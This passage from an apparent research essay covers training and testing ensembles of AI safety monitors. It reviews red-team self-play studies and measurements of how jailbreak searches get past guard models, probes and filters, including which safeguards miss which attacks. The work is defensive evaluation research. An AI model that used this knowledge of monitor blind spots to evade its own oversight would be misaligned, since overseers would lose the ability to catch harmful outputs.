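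The procedure doesn't require a new monitor to differ from the earlier ones. Suppose a fourth monitor trains on the equal mixture of stories, code words and long documents and learns to miss only 20% of each. The defender's best mixture then uses this monitor for every request instead of the three specialists. Population training has produced a single, more robust monitor rather than a diverse set.

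Dropping the specialists could be a mistake for an operator with an any-flag rule. The mixture draws one monitor at random for each request, which lets 40% of attacks through. Running all three specialists on every request would let through at most 10% of each kind of attack, or 2.4% if their misses were independent, but would raise more false alarms. The equilibrium calculation leaves this option out because each entry in the table pairs one attack with one monitor.

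A developer could change the game so that the defender chooses a set of monitors and an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. The best new monitor would then be the one that catches the most attacks the existing set misses. The experiments below all used the ordinary game or a simpler version of it, and nearly all trained chat models or agents to resist attacks instead of training monitors to detect them.

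### Experiments with populations

The idea of improving programs by making them compete is older than language models. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites 1993 work on it by Angeline and Pollack. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applied the idea to a problem close to monitoring, using double oracle to decide which security alerts to investigate. The attacker chose a set of attacks, the defender chose a set of alerts, and reinforcement learning approximated each side's best response.

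*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied PSRO to language models. Attackers and targets, each with three billion parameters, held three-round conversations, and a reward model scored how harmful each answer was. Each iteration trained a new attacker and a new target against mixtures of earlier opponents. The attackers also received a diversity bonus, since a best response need not differ from earlier attackers. The convergence proof requires this bonus to shrink to zero over time.

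Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the harmfulness score's scale. The success rate of human-written opening attacks fell from 52% to 1%, but attacks in later rounds still succeeded about 10% of the time. The last attacker succeeded against the untrained target 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the untrained attacker.

Ma and colleagues compared these models with others trained against one fixed opponent. Scores above zero in the table mean the answers were harmful on average.

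| Attacker | Target | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed target | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed target | From the population | −6.90 |

Models trained against a single opponent beat that opponent easily but lost clearly to models from the population. This is good evidence against training with a fixed opponent. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping an archive of old models, because the comparison didn't include an attacker and a target that trained together without one.

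*GPT-Red* describes a far larger experiment, which used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. The attack generator trained against many defenders at once, most of which trained alongside it. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the generator often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An early version trained against nine frozen defenders. When the team replayed the attacks found against each one on the other eight, many didn't transfer, so the generator had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

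OpenAI then used the finished generator's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, the generator found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's summary of *GPT-Red*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the generator's direct injections, where the attacker writes to the model as its user. GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests, which used the strongest indirect attacks, whole datasets and one whole domain that the team had held out of training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of those attacks, depending on the test. The training clearly helped, but the 0.05% failure rate is for the kind of attack the model had trained on.

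Training can in theory go in circles, but these two studies found little sign of this when they tested models from different stages of training against one another. In *GPT-Red*, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. An attacker that trained alone against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. Ma and colleagues found steady improvement on both sides. They also saw the variance of the payoffs rise and then fall, which they interpret as a sign of rock-paper-scissors relationships midway through training. Variance can rise for other reasons, though, so the steady improvement is stronger evidence.

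### Self-play without an archive

Most work from 2025 and 2026 uses *self-play*, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other's current versions. Self-play is simpler than PSRO because it doesn't require storing earlier models or computing mixtures.

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the result. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, which is the counterpart to a false alarm. Liu and colleagues compared this method with training only one of the roles.

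An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, a Qwen2.5 defender with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 74% of prompts before training, 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 37% after self-play. Both trained versions also practised ordinary conversation to preserve their quality. On another collection, called DAN, both kinds of training resulted in about 10% harmful answers. An adaptive attack spread over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time after self-play, compared with 76% before training.

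In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a method called AdvGRPO to train separate attackers and defenders in alternation, switching every ten steps. AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone. Otherwise the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The table compares defenders built on the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also trains two separate models.

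| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

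AdvGame's defender resisted the most attacks but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests. The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, which suggests the quality of the opponent matters. The Self-RedTeam row is less certain, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took it from the AdvGame evaluation. In their own tests with the same base model, Liu and colleagues found that the defender gave harmful answers to 22% of DAN prompts and answered 96% of harmless requests.

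Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker narrowed to a few framings, which they suspect left the defender weak on DAN. Rewarding randomness in word choice helped slightly but was hard to tune, and another method that stabilises this randomness left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest training against a diverse pool of defenders, which is what *GPT-Red* did.

### How attack diversity shrinks

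Two studies from November 2026 examined this narrowing more closely. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce it in three runs. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters attacked Phi-4-mini, a small chat model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice with a reward only for success, and then the defender trained once. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and Tava computed

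diversity retention = Σ d(goal, now) / Σ d(goal, before training)

where d is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks for one goal. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and Tava treated a value reliably below 0.75 as a clear loss of diversity.

Retention at the end was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the loss in retention reflects length, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks grew in length. Comparing attacks of similar length gives a retention of 0.68 to 0.72. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals also grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three training batches to 63% in the last three.

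These runs had nothing to compare with, so they couldn't show whether training the defender helped. Tava's other study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions of the procedure, with one run of each:

| Version | Retention after 12 attacker updates | Retention after 24 | First update below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both train | 0.89 | 0.55 | 16 |
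| Defender stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 |
| Both train, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.71 | 19 |

Training the defender appears to have delayed the narrowing by six updates. By update 24, however, the runs with a changing defender and those with a fixed one differed by only 0.03, which was within the margin of error. Halving the learning rate preserved more diversity, but the attacker was also less successful.

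The size of the delay is doubtful. The first two versions already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates, before the defender had trained at all. The three runs in the earlier study, which used the same setup as the first version, fell below 0.75 at updates 10, 11 and 12, about when the run with a fixed defender did. At update 12 their diversity was still higher than that run's, at 0.70 to 0.76 compared with 0.50. Training the defender therefore probably slows the narrowing, but perhaps by less than six updates.

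The records of each run suggest that the defender made so little difference in the end because its updates were too weak. In the first 12 iterations, attacks similar to those that had worked in the previous iteration succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than others, and this advantage was no smaller just after the defender had trained. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still worked on the trained defender. Each defender update consisted of only about 12 optimisation steps, evidently too few to stop the attacker's main approach. In the three-monitor example, each patch works and the attacker has to switch, whereas here the attacker could keep using the same approach.

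This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found lasting diversity with self-play, since their defender trained continually. However, they compared attacks across many requests, whereas Tava compared attacks written for the same goal. Neither of Tava's studies varied the strength of the defender's training, kept earlier defenders as opponents or rewarded diversity, so they don't test the full population method.

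### One robust monitor or several different ones

None of these studies shows that population training gives monitors complementary blind spots. The self-play studies each produced a single defender. DuoGuard, which Liu and colleagues mention, also trains only one safety classifier, together with an attack generator. Ma and colleagues kept a population of target models but didn't reward them for differing from one another, and they reported average scores, not the share of attacks that succeed against every target.

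The nine-defender test in *GPT-Red* comes closest, because it directly shows that attacks on one defender often failed on others. But those defenders were frozen, so their differences came from earlier training, not from the game. OpenAI then used the generator to make one production model more robust.

Population training may also make monitors less complementary. In the three-monitor example, the monitors complement one another only because each has forgotten some attacks, and training against all past attacks is meant to prevent such forgetting. If it works perfectly, the newest monitor catches everything the older ones catch, so running an old one beside it adds only compute and false alarms. Training will probably fall short of this when the monitor is a small probe that can't learn every attack, in which case some older versions may still catch attacks that the newest one misses.

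A developer who keeps an archive can check this without more training by running the old monitors on attacks that get past the newest one. Testing whether the population itself helped would also require monitors trained in simpler ways. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders of AI agents together, includes one suitable baseline, in which the attacker stays fixed and only the defender trains. As with DVERGE, another useful baseline would be to train each monitor independently on all the known attacks. If those monitors together do as well as the population, the developer can keep the archive of attacks and stop training attackers and monitors against each other.

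## Testing whether the blind spots really differ

A developer who has trained several monitors to differ still has to check that they miss different attacks. The best example to follow is Alotaibi and Ahmed's August 2026 study of seven safeguards, although nobody had trained those safeguards to differ. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model with weak safety training. Five were monitors: an eight-billion-parameter guard model, two linear probes (one on an early layer and one on a middle layer), a filter that flags improbable text, and a simple check for unusual tokens. The other two changed how the model answered. One was a system prompt that encourages refusal. The other, an *aggregator*, had the model answer several slightly garbled copies of each prompt and went with the majority.

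Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search to look for fluent prompts that would get past each safeguard and draw harmful answers to 100 harmful requests. They ran every search three times with different random seeds, and did the same against the model with no safeguard.

### Three questions with different answers

Their method separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Are the same harmful requests reachable past each monitor, if the attacker can write a new prompt for each one?
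- Do the monitors fail on the same prompt?
- What gets past the assembled system when the attacker targets all of it?

Suppose monitor A catches every request disguised as a story but misses requests written in code words, and monitor B does the reverse. An attacker can get the same request past either monitor by changing the disguise, but no story or coded prompt gets past both. The monitors therefore seem to share all their blind spots if we compare which requests can get past each one, but none if we compare their misses on the same prompts. The formula for joint misses applies only when both monitors receive the same prompt. Neither comparison shows what an attacker could do by targeting both monitors at once, perhaps with a third kind of prompt.

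### Repeated attacks on the undefended model

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared which requests could get past each safeguard. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values look like strong evidence of shared blind spots if they aren't compared with a baseline.

The baseline comes from the repeated searches against the undefended model, which succeeded on much the same requests each time. The φ values between pairs of these runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. Because these runs involved no monitor, a pair of monitors needs a φ clearly above 0.62 for it to be evidence about the monitors. The two probes had the highest φ of any pair, but it was only 0.026 above the baseline. The baseline's own three values were spread over 0.09, and a typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so no pair was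 distinguishable from the baseline.

Much of the association arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When the team adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a model in which each request has its own difficulty and the safeguards otherwise fail independently. It predicted a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Eckhardt and Lee's theory describes the same effect in software.

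Pairs with the guard model had much lower φ values, from 0.01 to 0.11, but this doesn't mean that their blind spots were different. If two monitors have miss rates p₁ ≤ p₂, the highest possible φ is

φ_max = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model and 72% of the time against the filter for improbable text. With rates that far apart, φ could be at most about 0.11, and this pair's φ was 0.11. So φ was low even though practically every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

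Errors in grading can also raise or lower φ. The language model that graded responses as harmful or safe changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated identical calls. Alotaibi and Ahmed graded each distinct response five times, used the majority verdict and gave identical responses the same label. Two sets of grades for the same responses had a φ of 0.93, so most of the variation between runs came from the search, not the grader. The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from successful attacks. Counting those as safe would have understated success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points, so a second grader judged them. One author also relabelled 618 responses, most of them difficult cases. With those labels, the baseline was 0.59 and no pair exceeded it.

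### The same prompts, with and without safeguards

To find out whether the safeguards fail on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all eight searches and tested every safeguard on every prompt. They also ran the prompts on the undefended model, and the results couldn't be interpreted without that comparison.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Attacks that succeeded | φ with the undefended model |
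|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Check for unusual tokens | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1.00 with each other because neither blocked anything, so the model gave its usual response every time. The φ alone is not evidence that they have identical blind spots.

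A high block rate can be misleading too. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its φ with the undefended model was 0.97. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed without the probe. A developer should therefore count joint misses only among prompts that work on the undefended model.

### Attacks on the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked combinations of safeguards directly. They compared the results with a prediction that a developer could make from separate tests, which is the share of requests that an attacker could get past every safeguard in the combination individually.

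| Safeguards | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token check and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

None of the four pairs did better than its best member alone. The six-member stack did, but its improvement was less than half the predicted size. With all seven members, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison.

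Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards, but randomness in the search would produce a similar gap with no safeguards. One search against the undefended model succeeded on 74% of requests. With a φ of 0.62 between runs, two searches would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. A developer who treated two undefended runs as a pair of safeguards would therefore predict 67% and measure 74%, a gap much like those for the real pairs. Six undefended runs would all succeed on roughly 56% of requests, assuming success probabilities follow a beta distribution. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards undermined one another, but a good reason not to predict a system's robustness from the overlap between separate runs.

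The result for harmless requests is harder to explain by chance. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had led it to refuse alone, and the total was the same in all three repetitions. On another 400 harmless requests, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, so they can interact, much like the safety reminder and safety training that Long and colleagues combined.

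### A second model and a second attacker

The team repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily, and on Vicuna with the language-model attacker that rewrites its own prompts.

| | Vicuna, automated search | Vicuna, rewriting attacker | Llama-2, automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against the undefended model | 74% | 22% | 15% |
| Baseline φ (range over pairs of runs) | 0.62 (0.56–0.66) | 0.30 (0.18–0.40) | 0.30 (0.17–0.50) |
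| Largest excess of any pair over the baseline | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Association explained by difficulty | 71% | 48% | 34% |
| Success against the guard model | 3% | 19% | 1% |

No pair could be distinguished from the baseline with the rewriting attacker either. The two attackers got past the guard model on mostly different attempts. The rewriting attacker succeeded on 55 attempts where the automated search failed, and the reverse happened on six.

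The Llama-2 results show how unstable such a baseline can be. After two runs it was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to clearly confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, leaving eight pairs above it, though all were within the baseline's own scatter. Three runs are therefore a bare minimum. The six-member stack again did worse than predicted, with 6.3% of attacks succeeding instead of the predicted 1.3%. It also did slightly worse than its best member alone, against which 5.3% succeeded.

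Both targets are seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the study used one set of 100 requests and no multi-turn conversations, so the φ values may not hold for current production systems. A more basic limit is that estimating φ requires failures. The method was therefore most informative about safeguards that hardly worked and least informative about the guard model, the one a developer would rely on. For strong monitors, the practical alternative is to search harder for joint misses and count them.

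### Which statistic to report

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten statistics that researchers use for diversity. Several of them come from a simple count for two monitors. Let a be the number of attacks that both catch, b and c the numbers that only one or only the other catches, and d the number that both miss, with n attacks in total. Then

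- Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)
- φ = (ad − bc)/√((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))
- disagreement = (b + c)/n
- double fault = d/n
- generalised diversity = 1 − 2d/(b + c + 2d)

Double fault is the joint-miss rate, the share of attacks that both monitors miss. Generalised diversity is the chance that when one monitor misses an attack, the other catches it. The table shows both measures, calculated for two of the monitor pairs that Yang tested on 560 dangerous agent actions.

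| Statistic | Two language-model judges | Pattern filter and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Disagreement | 10.7% | 21.4% |
| Double fault | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Generalised diversity | 51% | 90% |

All five measures favour the filter and judge here, but their results can differ. Q is useful for detecting when a weak monitor misses everything that a strong one misses, because it is then 1 even if unequal miss rates keep φ low. But Q is −1 whenever both monitors miss some attacks and the test finds no joint miss, even if the test is very small. Disagreement can be the same for two monitors that are usually right as for two that are usually wrong.

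None of the statistics reliably predicts how good a real ensemble is. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 sets of three simple classifiers for breast-cancer data and measured how much a majority vote improved on each set's best member. The rank correlation between this improvement and any of the ten statistics was at most 0.38 in absolute value. It was above 0.93 in simulated ensembles where all pairs of classifiers were about equally dependent, but real pairs are rarely so uniform. For monitors under an any-flag rule, the main result should be the share of attacks that every monitor misses at a fixed combined false-alarm rate, with the other statistics used mainly to help explain it.

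It also helps to report what each monitor catches that the others miss. Yang gave the pattern filter extra rules for cloud systems, which cut the filter's misses by a fifth. But the extra rules caught none of the actions that any set of three judges had missed.

### The baseline decides the verdict

Whether two monitors fail together more than expected depends on what the developer expects. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much this matters, using the same two collections of multiple-choice questions as Kim and colleagues. If the baseline allowed only for some models being more accurate than others, the models' errors were clearly correlated. Jo and colleagues then let each question have its own difficulty, using

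P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢ·θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation left over after this adjustment was much smaller, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of shared errors. The answer also depends on which models are compared. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no correlation remained, but it reappeared when they added models from other companies. If every model in a comparison shares a blind spot, the calculation simply treats the affected questions as hard.

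The same could easily happen with monitors built from one pretrained model. Yang's results show how uncertain the adjustment is in practice. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other monitors Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang defined a miss.

Jo and colleagues recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable ones. Adjusting for a baseline can help explain why two monitors fail together, but it doesn't make the system safer, since an attacker can use a joint miss whatever caused it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's finding that no pair exceeded the baseline is therefore compatible with most attacks getting past most of their safeguards.

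The most useful baseline for testing whether a training method made monitors differ is a control set of monitors trained without it. If both sets face the same attacks, differences in the attacks' difficulty affect both, so the developer doesn't have to model them.

### How many attacks a test needs

If none of n independent attacks gets past every monitor, the 95% upper bound on the joint-miss rate is

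1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 attacks, the bound is about 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the corresponding figure for a 1% rate as 299 trials. A few joint misses raise the bound quickly:

| Joint misses in 3,000 attacks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.56% |

The bound holds only for the distribution of attacks in the test. Suppose one attack in 10,000 belongs to a class that always gets past every monitor. A test with 3,000 attacks would have a 74% chance of containing none from that class.

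The trials must also be independent. A developer might reach 3,000 by writing 30 prompts for each of 100 requests. If outcomes for the same request had a correlation of 0.62, as the repeated runs on Vicuna did, these trials would be equivalent to only 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.62), or about 158 independent ones. The upper bound would then be about 1.9% instead of 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises this problem with AI developers' published results. Some count repeated attempts at a single task, while others count tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A rate reported as 0% without the number of trials may also be a small nonzero rate that was rounded down.

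Finding no significant correlation between two monitors' misses doesn't show that the misses are independent. Yang found no significant correlation between the pattern filter's misses and those of any of four judges, but even 560 actions weren't enough to establish that the misses were close to independent. A looser criterion, that φ must be below 0.30, didn't rule out overlapping misses. Two judges whose misses clearly overlapped also met it, because their unequal miss rates kept φ below 0.27 however much the misses overlapped.

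### A test for monitors trained to differ

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Decide in advance how the verdicts combine, what counts as a miss and who judges whether an attack worked. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.
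2. Hold out whole families of attacks from training, threshold setting and the choice of monitors. With a random split, near-copies of the same attack can end up in both training and test data.
3. Train a control set with the same number of monitors, the same data and the same total compute, but without the method for making them differ. If that method doubles the cost of training, the control monitors should get the extra compute as longer training or larger models. Train several versions of both sets with different random seeds.
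4. Set the thresholds so that both sets have the same combined false-alarm rate on recent harmless traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe to flag 1% of general instructions, and it flagged 26% of the harmless requests in their benchmark.
5. Run every monitor and the undefended model on the same held-out prompts. Count the prompts that work on the model and get past every monitor in a set.
6. Give adaptive attackers the same budget against each complete set. Use at least two kinds of attacker and three runs of each, and record how much effort the first success takes as well as the success rate.

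Using the same prompts for both sets makes the comparison in step 5 more precise. Suppose that, of 2,000 independent held-out attacks, 60 get past the control set, 40 get past the set trained to differ, and 25 get past both. The comparison depends on the 35 attacks that only the control set misses and the 15 that only the other set misses. If the sets were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time. That would be good evidence that the set trained to differ misses fewer attacks than this control set, but the developer would need the other training runs to show that the method itself helps.

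The control set also makes a failed adaptive attack easier to interpret. Kaur points out that such a failure is informative only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a worse system. Suppose an attacker succeeds 90% of the time against weak systems and 10% of the time against strong ones. A single failure then multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If weak systems had a harm rate of 0.1% on a fixed benchmark and strong ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. If the attacker fails against both the control set and the set trained to differ, the developer has learned little about which is better and needs a stronger attacker.

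A set that does better than the control set only on the held-out prompts may just have learned a division of labour that suits those prompts. The developer should keep it only if it also does better against adaptive attackers, and otherwise use the control set, which is simpler.

### Estimating what the attack generators missed

A developer can compare two sets of attack generators in much the same way. Each set gets the same number of attempts against the same frozen monitors. Someone who doesn't know which set produced each attack then groups the successful attacks by the weakness they exploit. The better set finds more distinct weaknesses in total.

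It is harder to know how many weaknesses neither set found. Ecologists estimate animal populations by *capture–recapture*, in which they mark the animals they catch and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software developers can do the same with two teams of testers, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes. If two generators find N_A and N_B weaknesses and share N_AB of them, the estimated total is

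N = N_A × N_B / N_AB

Suppose generator A finds 40 weaknesses and generator B finds 30, 12 of which A also found. A has then found 40% of the weaknesses B found. If A also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are about 100 in total. The two generators have found 58 of them, so about 42 remain unfound. Even if every assumption holds, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

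The formula assumes that finding a weakness with one generator doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. Training generators to differ deliberately breaks this assumption. The table shows what happens if there really are 100 weaknesses and the generators still find 40 and 30:

| Weaknesses found by both | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
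| 24 (similar generators) | 46 | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 12 (independent) | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 (trained apart) | 67 | 400 | 333 | 33 |

With only three shared weaknesses, the estimate is 400, four times the true number. In the formula, low overlap implies many undiscovered weaknesses, but here the training caused it. The error with similar generators is more dangerous, because the developer would believe that testing was nearly complete when more than half of the weaknesses remained. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes the same two biases in public health. The estimate is too low if people who appear in one survey are more likely to appear in another, and too high if they are less likely to.

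Two ordinary generators will probably produce an estimate that is too low, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others and both generators will tend to find the easy ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that some types of vulnerability in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox were rediscovered much more often than others. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists two further conditions. Records from the two sources must be matched correctly, and the population must not change in the meantime. For generators, someone has to recognise when two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness, and the developer can't retrain the monitors between the two searches.

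*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that dependence between two sources can't be detected from those two alone, and recommends using at least three. For generators trained apart, a simple approach is to pool their finds and compare the pool with the finds of a third generator that had no part in their training. If the pool contains 67 weaknesses and the third generator finds 30, of which 20 are in the pool, the estimated total is 67 × 30/20, or about 100. The lack of overlap within the pool no longer matters, but the third generator still has to be independent of the pool as a whole. Human red-teamers could replace the third generator.

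Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether more testing is worthwhile. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If 2,000 attempts reveal 30 weaknesses and six of them appear only once, the chance is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that holds however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. An ordinary 95% bound would be too optimistic if the developer kept checking and stopped at the first good result. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new bound was also tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

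This approach suits generators trained separately, because it doesn't use the overlap between them. The developer can freeze the generators, pick one at random for each attempt and treat the mixture as a single source. The estimate then covers only what that mixture is likely to find. A weakness that none of the generators can find doesn't affect the estimate, so when the estimate is near zero, the developer should try a different kind of attacker.
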